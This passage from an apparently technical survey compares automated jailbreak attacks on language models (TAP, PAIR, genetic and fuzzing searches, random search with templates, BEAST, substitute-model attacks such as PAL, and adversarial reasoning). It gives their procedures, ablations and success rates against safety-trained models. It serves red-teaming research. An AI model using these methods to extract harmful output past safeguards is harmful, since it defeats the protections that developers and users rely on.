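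Suppose TAP has two conversations with the colour assistant and writes two new prompts for each. One of the four asks how bananas taste, and the evaluator removes it. The other three receive scores of 1, 3 and 6, and TAP keeps the best two. The reply that scored 1 may have been "I can't name colours, even in a poem", which would have steered the attacker model away from poems. TAP deletes that reply along with the rest of the conversation. It uses scores to choose which conversations to keep, and uses the text of replies only within the ones it keeps.

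Mehrotra and colleagues tested versions of the attack on GPT-4 Turbo with 50 harmful requests.

| Version | ASR | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| TAP without the off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| TAP without branching, repeated 40 times | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

The off-topic check uses no feedback from the target model, because it runs before the program sends the prompt. It still more than halves the number of target calls and raises the success rate. According to the researchers, the success rate rises because off-topic prompts can otherwise take the limited places from relevant ones.

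In the version without branching, the attacker model writes only one new prompt per conversation, so there are no alternatives to choose between by score. This version's low success rate suggests that selection by score is valuable. But branching also gives the attacker model several chances to respond to the same reply, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. GPT-4 was both the evaluator during the search and the final judge, which may have helped the versions that rely most on its scores.

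### Genetic and fuzzing attacks

A genetic algorithm scores each prompt in a population, deletes the lowest-scoring ones, and creates new prompts by altering the survivors or combining parts of two of them. Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a tool feeds a program altered inputs and keeps those that produce interesting results, such as a crash. A jailbreak fuzzer does the same with a pool of prompts.

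In their basic form, both methods need only a number for each prompt. ContextualJailbreak, a recent example mentioned in *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), runs an evolutionary search over simulated conversations and uses graded scores from a judge. Some genetic attacks get the number from something other than the reply. AutoDAN, for instance, uses likelihoods, so it is a grey-box attack.

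When a judge scores the replies, no other part of the attack reads them. If the colour assistant answers one prompt with the hint about the rainbow and another with "the same as a lemon", the judge might give both replies a 5. The program would then alter the two prompts in the same way, without using either hint. But a false reason for refusing can't mislead the program, because it receives only the score.

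Selection in these attacks also works only if the scores vary. If every prompt in the population gets a flat refusal and the lowest score, the program has no basis for choosing between them. The REINFORCE attack has the same problem when all its sampled replies are refusals. One solution is to start from prompts that already work. Mehrotra and colleagues note that an early attack by Yu, Lin, Yu and Xing uses language models to write new prompts but needs successful jailbreaks as seeds. Most of the knowledge in such an attack therefore comes from the seeds and the model that alters them, while the replies are used only to rank the prompts.

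### The attacker model's prior knowledge

A program can follow a gradient using arithmetic alone, but a reply helps only a reader who can interpret it. For example, "the third band of a rainbow" gives away the answer only to someone who knows the order of the colours. An attacker model has this kind of knowledge from its training, along with a sense of how people phrase requests and what tends to persuade, and its instructions supply more.

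Chao and colleagues measured how the attacker model's instructions affect PAIR, with Vicuna as the target. PAIR succeeded for 93% of requests with the full instructions, 76% without the example prompts, and 87% without the written assessments. Giving the attacker model examples before the search therefore mattered more than having it write out its reasoning during the search.

The choice of attacker model also makes a large difference. With Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR succeeded for 88% of requests and needed 10 calls to the target model per success. With Vicuna, it succeeded for 78% and needed 20. GPT-3.5 did worst, at 69%, although it was the largest of the three. The researchers suspect that its safety training interfered and that it had more trouble producing the required format.

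*Diagnose Before You Refine* reports a similar swap, with a limit of ten target calls against Qwen2.5-7B. When Vicuna replaced Mixtral as the attacker, PAIR's success rate fell from 57% to 37%, and TAP's fell from 76% to 32%, leaving it slightly behind PAIR. The paper's own attack fell only from 86% to 78%. It gives the attacker model a ready-made strategy and specifies which aspect of the answer to improve. The drop may be smaller because this leaves the attacker model less to work out, but the attack's search also differs in other ways.

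Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied the role of the attacker model on a much larger scale, testing more than 600 pairs of attacker and target with PAIR, TAP and two other attacks. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. For most targets, success declined gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, about 62%, and fell sharply beyond it.

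The researchers express the difference between an attacker with score a and a target with score t as a capability gap:

gap = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t))

They then fit a curve for the success rate:

log(ASR / (1 − ASR)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The two constants are medians across all targets except Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B. For an attacker that scores 50% on the exam, the curve gives the following predictions.

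| Target's exam score | Capability gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | +1 | 72% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% |
| 73% | −1 | 7.5% |

Llama 3 8B and the three Llama 2 models were much harder to attack than their capability scores suggest. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training, which also made Llama 2 refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. These results show that a developer can make even a fairly weak model difficult to jailbreak.

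The researchers also use the curve to forecast that human testers will become less effective as models improve. This forecast treats a person as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 89.8%. Unlike the attacks in the study, people can reuse a trick across requests and learn over months, so the forecast is much less reliable than the results for models.

The study doesn't show how much of stronger attackers' success comes from understanding replies better and how much comes from writing better first prompts, before they have read any reply. Success correlated most strongly with the social-science parts of the exam, which might reflect skill in persuasion, and that skill would help with the first prompt as much as with later ones.

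In the same study, Panfilov and colleagues also ran PAIR with two fixed attacker models and varied the judge that gave them feedback. When they counted an attack as successful if any of its 25 prompts worked, the choice of judge made almost no difference. When they counted only the prompt that the judge ranked first, better judges gave higher success rates. A more accurate judge thus helped pick out the best prompt but didn't help the attacker model write better ones.

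### Sampling without feedback

Independent sampling is the baseline for measuring what feedback contributes. N tries succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ, where θ is the chance of success on one try. A test set contains many requests with different values of θ, so the expected success rate is

ASR(N) = the average of 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ over all requests

The share of requests on which an attacker succeeds within a given number of tries depends on how θ, the chance of success per try, varies across requests, as well as on its average. Suppose the average is 5%. If every request has a 5% chance per try, the attacker succeeds on 40% of requests within ten tries and 99% within 100. If half the requests have a 10% chance and the other half have none, the attacker succeeds on 33% within ten tries and only 50% within 100.

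Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the spread of θ from a small number of tries. They assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. After n tries per request, they fit both parameters to the number of successes for each request. The share of requests that still resist then shrinks as a power of the number of tries:

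ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n / N)^α

If 100 tries succeed for 70% of requests and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that 1,000 tries will succeed for 88%. A small α means that many requests have a success probability per try close to zero, so the success rate rises slowly with extra tries.

A simpler method would insert each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ, but this is inaccurate for difficult requests. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per try has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 tries. The simple method would then predict that it never succeeds, even though the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 99%. Feng and colleagues compared both methods on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attackers, two targets and two judges. When predicting success at 1,000 tries from 100 tries, their estimator was off by 1.66 percentage points on average and the simple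 method by 12.04.

One of the three attackers changed letters and capitalisation at random, without using the target's responses or any persuasion technique. With 1,000 tries, it succeeded for 93% of requests against GPT-4.1 mini and 98% against Llama 3.1 8B, according to the HarmBench classifier. Against GPT-4.1 mini, it was initially less successful than an attacker model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but it had overtaken that model by the fifteenth try. The ranking of attacks can therefore change between one try and fifteen, which matters when comparing an attack that samples with one that uses feedback.

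Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of a request's success probability follows a roughly normal distribution, which leaves fewer nearly impossible requests than a beta distribution does. The exponent grows slowly with the number of tries, so when that number is very large, the remaining requests succeed faster than a fixed power law would predict. Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 variations of each prompt and used it to predict results for 10,000. Most of these experiments added random noise to the prompt's embeddings, which requires white-box access, although the model's structure also held for random changes to characters.

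Biroli points out that neither formula applies directly to PAIR, because PAIR's later prompts depend on earlier replies. A tester can still use the formulas for the baseline by sampling first prompts from PAIR's attacker model and fitting a curve to the results, then check whether the full attack beats the curve at the same number of target calls.

### What reading the replies adds

The closest result to this comparison is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where repeating the first turn worked better than continuing with feedback. This was found in initial experiments with one set-up, which also included a monitor. An attacker model that sees its failed attempts may keep producing variations on them, much as PAIR's attacker did in very long conversations.

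The timing of successes also suggests that feedback plays a modest role. When Franco ran TAP for up to three steps, the first step produced 247 of 477 successes against Fable 5 and 364 of 670 against its successor, Fable 5.1. In TAP's standard design, the attacker model hasn't yet received a reply at that step, so more than half of the successes came from prompts written without feedback. The later steps nearly doubled the total, but they also added tries, and independent sampling would also have gained some successes from extra tries.

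Franco also tested a persuasion attack that rewrites each request once and uses no replies. It succeeded for 3.0% of requests against Opus 4.8, 0.4% against Fable 5 and 7.6% against Fable 5.1, compared with 8.5%, 5.0% and 8.8% for TAP. TAP's success rate was about twelve times as high against Fable 5 but only slightly higher against Fable 5.1. Because TAP sends several prompts per request, even the large differences combine the effects of feedback and extra tries. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, which may partly explain why Fable 5.1 did worse.

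Gong and colleagues' defence alters the feedback by rewriting each reply before the attacker sees it. The rewritten reply keeps the original meaning but looks more harmful to a judge. PAIR's success rate fell from 64% to 30% and TAP's from 80% to 36%. They measured success on the original reply at the point where the attack ended, so a reply that looked harmful only because of the rewriting didn't count.

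This result shows that both attacks depend on their judge, but not how much a good judge helps them. A false top score ends the search before it has found anything, which alone could explain much of the drop in PAIR, whose first prompts don't depend on feedback. In a test of this explanation on X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a request over several turns, the defence cut the success rate from 73% to 17%, or to 31% when the attack was allowed to continue after a top score. False stops therefore explain only part of the effect on X-Teaming. The rest could come from scores that steer the attack in the wrong direction, which wouldn't affect an attacker who samples independently.

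An experiment in *MEEA* (2025) removes some of the feedback instead of distorting it. MEEA sends a chain of prompts over several turns and improves the chain by simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck. It scores each attempt by a judge's verdict, how toxic the text is and how close the text is in meaning to the request.

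| Version | ASR, Llama 3.1 8B | ASR, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Search guided by the judge's score alone | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| No search, only the initial prompts | 75.1% | 71.6% |

Searching with the judge's score alone beat not searching by only 1.2 points on one model and 5.4 on the other. Most of the search's gain came from the richer signals. All three signals are numbers, however, so this is stronger evidence that a single score is a weak signal than that reading the text helps.

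None of these experiments removes only the target's reply from PAIR. Chao and colleagues removed the examples and the assessments, but the attacker model could still read every reply. A clean test would replace each reply with one from an unrelated conversation and keep the attacker model, the judge and the number of target calls the same. If the success rate stayed the same, PAIR's later prompts would be little more than extra samples.

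Language models can use written feedback when it is informative enough. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025), one model compares several prompts, ordered by their loss, and writes advice based on the differences. After reading this advice, the attacker model became more likely to produce the prompts with lower losses and less likely to produce the others. The lowest loss found kept falling until about the tenth round. The attacker model learns which of two failed prompts came closer to working, which it couldn't learn from two identical refusals. But the loss comes from the target model's token probabilities, so an attacker who sees only replies can't use this method on the target directly.

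## Token probabilities and substitute models

Some services return next-token probabilities along with the text of a reply. An attacker can use them to compute the token-forcing loss of any prompt they try, but not its gradient. An attacker who gets only text can compute gradients on an open substitute model and hope they also apply to the target. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) rates attacks that use probabilities as highly competitive with gradient attacks, but warns that they may weaken when a service hides the probabilities.

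### Random search

The simplest way to use the loss is to change the prompt at random and keep the changes that help. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, built an attack on this idea:

1. The program puts the request into a handwritten template, which tells the model how to begin its reply, and adds a suffix.
2. It replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix.
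3. It sends the prompt to the target and reads the log-probability of one chosen token, such as "Sure", at the start of the reply.
4. If the log-probability has risen, it keeps the new suffix. Otherwise it goes back to the old one. Then it returns to step 2.

Suppose the chatbot that refuses to write limericks has a 0.02 probability of beginning its reply with "Sure", and one change raises this to 0.021. The log-probability rises from −3.91 to −3.86, so the program keeps the change. After 66 improvements of the same relative size, the probability is 0.5.

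Zou and colleagues had decided that forcing a single token constrains the reply too little. In this attack, the template makes up for that by also specifying how the rest of the reply should look. The researchers used 50 harmful requests to measure what each part of the attack contributes, and counted a reply as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the top score.

| Target model | Template alone | With random search | With self-transfer as well |
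|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | about 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |

Self-transfer means starting the search on a difficult request from a suffix that already worked on an easier one. On Llama-2, it contributed as much to the attack's success as the search itself did.

Random search also depends on the template. On R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, the standard template with random search and self-transfer succeeded on only 12% of requests. A different template, which included an example of the unwanted behaviour, succeeded on 90% without search and 100% with it. Similarly, on GPT-4o the standard template failed on every request and random search barely helped, while a template rewritten for that model succeeded on 72% without search. Loss values show which of two similar prompts is better, but a search that changes only the suffix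 can't fix a template that doesn't suit the model.

The log-probabilities can also be noisy. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same prompt 1,000 times with fixed settings and got varying values. This noise can lead a program to accept a change that did nothing, and they found that it made random search less effective. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) measured the noise on a related model in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*. The loss of one prompt had a standard deviation of 0.068, while the losses of the best and worst prompts their program kept usually differed by at least 3. Noise of that size matters mainly when a search has nearly stalled and the remaining prompts have similar losses.

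Random search is slow when only a few tokens in the vocabulary can help. Andriushchenko and colleagues faced this problem in a competition to find trigger phrases that the organisers had planted in five models during training. All five models came from the same base model, so the researchers compared their embeddings and kept the tokens whose embeddings differed the most. For four of the models, this could cut a vocabulary of 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. Random search over such pools won the competition. Like the gradient in GCG, the comparison of embeddings supplied a shortlist of tokens and required access to the weights.

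### Beam search

An attack can also draw its candidate tokens from the target model's own predictions. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) describes BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time with beam search, extending several partial suffixes in parallel and keeping only the best ones.

In the limerick case, the program might start from "Write a limerick about a cat" and sample two likely next tokens from the model, such as "who" and "and". It then samples two tokens to follow each, which gives four suffixes of two tokens. It computes the loss of all four, keeps the best two and extends those in the same way until the suffix reaches its planned length.

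BEAST's suffixes tend to be readable because every token was a plausible continuation when BEAST added it. The number of loss evaluations is also known in advance. A beam of ten suffixes with ten continuations each needs 100 evaluations for every token after the first, or 1,900 for a suffix of 20 tokens. But BEAST never changes a token once it has been added, whereas GCG and random search can revise any position at any time. BEAST also needs the model's predictions for how the user's message would continue, which a chat service normally doesn't provide.

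With a limit of one minute per request on a single graphics processor, BEAST succeeded on 89% of requests against Vicuna-7B, while the best competing attack succeeded on 46%. BEAST's success rate was 66% in ten seconds and 98% in under three minutes. Sadasivan and colleagues used a lenient test, sampling five replies per prompt and looking for standard refusal phrases, and Vicuna is an easy target. Their results are therefore better evidence of how quickly an attack can work without gradients than of how often it gets a harmful answer.

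### What it costs to rebuild a gradient

In principle, an attacker who sees only loss values can reconstruct the gradient one coordinate at a time, as Chen and colleagues did for images. With d coordinates, this takes at least d + 1 evaluations, including one at the starting point.

A backward pass takes far less computation. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the whole gradient of a single quantity takes less than six times as long as evaluating the quantity once, and typically two to three times as long, however many coordinates there are. It needs more memory, because the program has to store intermediate results. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, gives a limit of four times and says this discovery seemed to destroy the last arguments for optimising without derivatives.

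In the earlier example of a 20-token suffix, all 640,000 entries of the token gradient can be computed from the derivatives with respect to the 20 embeddings. Each embedding in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so estimating all 81,920 derivatives takes 81,921 evaluations. This requires feeding altered embeddings into the model, and anyone with that access could simply run a backward pass instead. An outsider has to send whole tokens, and testing every possible single swap takes 639,980 evaluations, although this gives the exact loss after each swap, which a gradient only approximates.

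A cheaper method changes all the coordinates at once, in a random direction z, by a tiny step u:

estimate = z · [f(x + uz) − f(x)] / u

The earlier toy loss, L(e) = (e₁ − 1)² + 2e₂², has the gradient (−2, 0) at the point (0, 0). In the direction (1, 1), the loss changes at a rate of −2, so the estimate is (−2, −2). In the direction (1, −1), the rate is also −2, so the estimate is (−2, 2). Each estimate is wrong in its second coordinate, but their average is correct. Each estimate has a squared length of 8, compared with 4 for the true gradient. With d coordinates, the squared length is on average d times too large, so a program has to take smaller steps and many more of them.

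Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, worked out how many more. After k steps, the guaranteed error is roughly

- C / √k with gradients
- C · √d / √k with pairs of loss values

where C depends on how steep the function is and how large the region is. A program without gradients therefore needs d times as many steps to guarantee the same error. Duchi and colleagues also proved that no method using such values can do much better in general. Nesterov reached a similar conclusion, that random methods without gradients usually need at most d times as many iterations, and the later journal version with Spokoiny, *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, states the same bound.

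Taken literally, this would mean 81,920 times as many steps for the 20-token suffix. The real increase is much smaller, because prompts don't meet the theorems' assumptions. The guarantees are for convex functions, which have no false minima where a search could get stuck, and a language model's loss isn't convex. The estimates also need tiny steps, while an attacker has to swap whole tokens. Most importantly, the theorems compare random estimates with a method that follows the gradient. GCG uses the gradient only to make a rough shortlist, so losing it slows the attack less.

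Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, measured how much gradients help by removing them from GCG++, their improved version of GCG, and drawing the candidates at random instead. After 1,000 steps against Llama-2-7B, the model produced the chosen opening word for word on 94% of requests with gradients and 78% without them. The original GCG, which used gradients, reached 56%. Much of the improvement over GCG came from allowing for the space with which Llama-2 nearly always begins its replies. This change to the target text alone raised GCG from 56% to 76%.

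Hayase and colleagues also found, on Vicuna-7B, that the gradient helped less than better engineering did. Their version of GCG first tries one swap at every position and then concentrates on the position where the loss fell most. It needed about half as many loss evaluations as the original GCG, and it still beat the original by about 30% when they replaced the gradient-based proposals with random ones.

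In *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) estimate a gradient from text that the model generates, without a backward pass. They used small transformers trained on synthetic sequences, each made by drawing a hidden rule and then drawing tokens from it. Their program samples sequences from the model once, infers which rule each one implies, and reweights the samples to estimate how a different prompt would change the output, so the search needs no further calls to the model. The method clearly beat GCG on some tasks with one type of data, but GCG did as well or better on the other type. It relies on knowing what family of rules produced the training data, which nobody knows for a chat model.

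### Gradients and loss values at equal computation

These experiments varied one attack at a time. *Claudini* (2026) compares 33 published methods on a single task, with 10¹⁷ FLOPs of computation for each. The task is to find a short prompt that makes a model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The table gives the average loss across five open models for GCG, the five methods without gradients and the two methods that did worst.

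| Method | Uses gradients | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Yes | 4.43 |
| LLS, a genetic algorithm | No | 10.51 |
| PRS, the random search described above | No | 12.33 |
| RAILS | No | 13.01 |
| BEAST | No | 13.58 |
| BoN, random changes kept if they lower the loss | No | 15.73 |
| Reg-Relax | Yes | 16.48 |
| COLD-Attack | Yes | 17.77 |

GCG had a lower loss than every method without gradients on each of the five models. Those methods skip the backward pass, which leaves them more computation for testing prompts, but the gradient helped more than the extra tests. Reg-Relax and COLD-Attack, two continuous-relaxation methods, also use gradients but did worse than random changes.

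The table shows how well each method lowers the loss on meaningless text, not how often it jailbreaks a model. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed everything specific to safety training. They ran random search without its template and prepared starting suffixes, and required it to force all ten tokens instead of only the first. The removed features had made it so effective against Llama-2 and Llama-3.

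The two measures can give very different results for the same attack. The REINFORCE version of GCG beat ordinary GCG on all five models on which Geisler and colleagues tested it with harmful requests, but in this comparison its average loss was about 16, slightly worse than BoN. The researchers who ran this comparison had replaced the attack's judge with a score for matching the random target tokens. Sampled replies almost never match a random string, so the score would have provided little useful feedback. GCG++ also did worse than GCG here, with a loss of 6.83, although it was much better at making Llama-2 produce an affirmative opening.

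Random targets probably also exaggerate the value of a gradient. A chat model already gives some probability to "Sure", and many changes in wording will raise it a little. Very few changes make a random string more likely, so a method without a gradient-based shortlist wastes nearly all its tests.

### When a prompt transfers from a substitute model

Zou and colleagues optimised prompts on Vicuna, then sent them to closed models. According to Hayase and colleagues, the prompts worked for 46% of requests on GPT-4 and 66% on Google's Bard, but only 2% on Claude.

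Sitawarin and colleagues give several reasons why a prompt might work on a model that wasn't used in the search. Most language models have a similar architecture and are trained on much the same web text, and many open models start from the same base model. Developers also train open models on conversations with commercial ones because this is cheap, and the open models pick up some of the commercial models' behaviour. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain why prompts found using Vicuna worked so much better on GPT-4 than on Claude.

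*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) describes an attack in which a substitute model generates prompts directly from a desired reply, without a search. According to the paper, the attack can succeed only if some of the prompts the substitute generates also work on the target. If some do, the chance of at least one success grows with the number of independently sampled prompts. For example, if each prompt has a 2% chance of working, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 will work.

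The overlap shrinks when the attacker wants something more specific, because far fewer prompts can make a model produce an exact sentence than can make it comply. Hayase and colleagues optimised prompts on one size of Vicuna to force exact harmful strings and then tried them on the other size. None worked in either direction, even though the two models come from the same family and had the same kind of training. None of the prompts from the smaller Vicuna worked on Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 2B either.

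Success can also vary widely among a single company's models, so testing one may not show how vulnerable the others are. Andriushchenko and colleagues combined their template with suffixes found by random search on GPT-4 and sent the resulting prompts to Anthropic's models, which didn't return probabilities. They succeeded on 100% of requests with Claude 3 Sonnet and 98% with Claude 3 Haiku, but on none with Claude 3 Opus or the older Claude 2.1.

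### Checking a substitute's suggestions on the target

An attacker with access to the target's probabilities doesn't have to rely on transfer alone. GCG needs the gradient to propose candidates but not to test them. Hayase and colleagues point out that the attacker can therefore filter candidates with a substitute and test the remaining ones on the target. Sitawarin and colleagues used the same idea in PAL, a proxy-guided attack ("proxy" is their word for a substitute).

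At each step, PAL computes the token gradient on the substitute and samples candidates as GCG does. It then computes each candidate's loss on the substitute and sends only those with the lowest loss to the target. It continues from the candidate with the lowest loss on the target. Suppose the limerick chatbot's loss for the current prompt is 4.0 and the program has four candidates.

| Candidate | Loss on the substitute | Loss on the target |
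|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| B | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| C | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| D | 4.0 | 2.6 |

An attack that relied only on transfer would choose A, which worsens the result on the target. If PAL can test three candidates, it tests A, B and C and continues from B. It never tests D, the best of the four, because the substitute ranked D last. A poor substitute therefore wastes tests and excludes good candidates, but it doesn't affect the choice among candidates that the target has scored.

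*GreedyPixel* (2025) makes this argument for attacks on image classifiers. Its attack changes one pixel at a time, in an order set by a substitute model, and keeps a change only if it strictly lowers the target's loss. The order saves queries when the two models agree, and checking the target's scores screens out bad changes when they don't. PAL is less strict. Like GCG, it moves at each step to the best candidate it has just tested, even if the loss has risen, though it saves the best suffix found so far.

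Sitawarin and colleagues tested PAL on Llama-2-7B as if it were a closed model that returned only a few probabilities, with Vicuna-7B as the substitute. Human annotators judged that PAL succeeded on 48% of 50 requests, and on 26% when random candidates replaced the substitute's. Both versions had the same limit of 25,000 queries, so the substitute's guidance made a real difference. TAP, which uses only replies, had reached 4% in earlier tests with a slightly different criterion. White-box success rates on the same model were much higher.

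PAL can also fine-tune the substitute on the target's replies during the attack to make the two models more alike. This raised the success rate on two versions of GPT-3.5 by four and six percentage points and lowered it on Llama-2 by six. Each difference amounts to two or three of the 50 requests, so it's unclear whether the fine-tuning helps.

Hayase and colleagues' results on exact strings show more clearly how much the target's scores help. With Vicuna 13B as the substitute and Vicuna 7B as the target, transfer alone never worked, while the combined attack produced 38.8% of the strings. The rate was 79.1% when the target served as its own substitute, so the differences between the two models roughly halved the success rate. In related experiments, a substitute worked best on a target of similar size. Vicuna 13B worked nearly as well on the 33B version as the 33B version did on itself,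 but the 7B version worked poorly on both larger models.

A substitute used as a filter doesn't need safety training. Against a version of GPT-3.5, Hayase and colleagues used a version of Mistral 7B that hadn't been trained to refuse requests. Searching on that model alone would be useless for transfer, since it has no refusals to overcome. As a filter, it only has to predict which wording makes a given text more likely, and the attack then uses the target's scores to choose among the candidates. The attack made GPT-3.5 produce 86% of the target strings. The starting prompts contributed to this result, since the researchers designed them to elicit each string and they worked for 28% of the strings without any search. When the searches started from random tokens instead, only 2 of the first 20 succeeded.

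### Loss values for an attacker model

All these programs use the loss to choose between token swaps. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* instead uses it to guide the written advice that one language model gives to an attacker model. The advising model receives the prompts ranked by loss, without the loss values, and another model revises the attacker model's instructions to include the advice. The program runs this process several times in parallel to produce several new sets of instructions, and scores each set by the lowest loss among the prompts it produces. It keeps the best sets in a list so it can return to an older one if the newer ones are worse.

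The researchers compared this attack with others on 50 HarmBench requests.

| Target model | GCG | Random search | PAIR | TAP | Adversarial reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 48% | 34% | 48% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44% | 100% | 66% | 76% | 88% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 0% | 22% | 32% | 44% |
| R2D2 | 0% | 12% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Random search and adversarial reasoning both rely on loss values, but against circuit breakers, random search succeeded on none of the requests and adversarial reasoning on 44%. Adversarial reasoning did better because its attacker model can rephrase the whole request, while random search only changes a suffix. Even the successful prompts had a high loss on this model, and the replies didn't begin with the chosen opening. Some started with a refusal and then complied. But successful prompts had a lower loss on average than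 failed ones, so relative loss was still informative even though a high loss didn't mean a prompt would fail.

Adversarial reasoning computes far more loss values than PAIR and TAP make target calls, so the extra computation could explain part of its lead. Two further tests suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. When the researchers let PAIR run for 15 rounds against Llama-2-7B instead of the usual three, it gained only two more successes, or 11% of its total, while adversarial reasoning found 37% of its successes after the third round. The researchers also reversed the order of the prompts, which changed only the information from the loss and kept the models and procedure the same. The advice reversed too, and the success rate fell.

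Loss values also made a weak attacker model more useful. When the less capable Vicuna replaced Mixtral as the attacker against Llama-3-8B, the success rate fell from 66% to 20% for PAIR and from 76% to 18% for TAP, but only from 88% to 64% for adversarial reasoning, which uses loss values.

To attack closed models, the researchers calculated the loss on a substitute model. They tried sending only the best prompt from each search, and also every prompt the search produced. The table shows the best result from any of three substitutes for each approach, and the result of a search that minimised the average loss of all three.

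| Target model | PAIR | TAP | Best prompt only | Every prompt | Every prompt, average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 88% | 42% | 94% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46% | 50% | 18% | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 28% | 4% | 18% | 36% |
| o1-preview | 16% | 20% | 14% | 30% | 56% |

The attack did worse than PAIR on all four models when it used only the prompt with the lowest loss on the substitute. Sending every prompt helped a great deal, as the overlap argument predicts. If the lowest-loss prompt fails on the target, one of the other 200 or so may still succeed. But sending them all takes more target calls than PAIR's usual limit of 90, so the comparison isn't like for like.

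Averaging the loss over three substitutes helped most on the two models that were hardest to attack and slightly reduced success on the other two. A prompt that works on three different models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them. An attacker also doesn't know in advance which single substitute will work best. On o1-preview, an attack that sent every prompt succeeded for 30% of requests with one substitute and 6% with another.

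## Measuring the information in bits

Gradients, loss values and replies take such different forms that they are hard to compare directly. Information theory offers a common unit, the bit. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. But a count of bits can refer to three different things:

- the size of a signal, such as the 640,000 numbers in a token gradient
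- how much an attacker learns from the signal about whether a prompt succeeds
- how much the signal helps the attacker choose the next prompt

Suppose exactly one of four prompts would get a limerick out of the chatbot that refuses to write them, and the attacker doesn't know which. The attacker tries one, and it fails. A bare refusal shows only that this prompt failed, so each of the other three has a one-in-three chance of working. But if the chatbot replies that it only writes limericks for teachers, and just one of the remaining prompts comes from a teacher, the attacker knows which to send next.

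### Entropy and mutual information

An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. The entropy of an unknown quantity is the average over all its possible outcomes:

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1 / p(x))

If there are M equally likely outcomes, the entropy is log₂ M, so the choice among four prompts has an entropy of 2 bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of a yes, it is

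h(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p))

This reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50% and falls to zero when the answer is certain.

Mutual information measures how much one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For a signal Z and a target T, it is

I(Z; T) = H(T) − H(T | Z)

where H(T | Z) is the average entropy of T that remains after the attacker has seen Z. Suppose a prompt has a 50% chance of working, and a quick check predicts correctly 90% of the time whether it will. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the check and h(0.1), or 0.47 bits, after it. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits.

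Under the data processing inequality, processing a signal can't increase its mutual information with the source. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, use this rule as a standard first step in proving that a task needs a certain amount of data. A judge that reduces a reply to a verdict may therefore lose some of the reply's information about the target model, but it can't add any.

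### One step of GCG

The earlier suffix has 20 positions with 32,000 possible tokens at each, so there are 640,000 possible swaps, and picking one takes 19.3 bits. If GCG shortlists 256 tokens per position and tests 512 candidates, those bits come from three sources.

| Stage | Swaps left | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist by gradient | 5,120 | at most 7.0 |
| Random draw | 512 | 3.3 |
| Exact testing | 1 | at most 9.0 |

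The random draw contributes no information about the target model. It discards nine-tenths of the shortlist by chance.

The gradient supplies the full 7 bits only if the best swap is always on the shortlist. If every swap is equally likely beforehand to be the best, and the shortlist contains the best swap half the time, the gradient supplies 2.5 bits. If the shortlist is no better than a random selection, the gradient supplies no information.

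The gradient takes up about 10 million bits when stored at 16 bits per number, over a million times as many as the program can get from the shortlist. GCG discards nearly all the rest of the gradient's information, including the order of the shortlisted tokens. That order probably contains little useful information, because the gradient ranks the tokens poorly.

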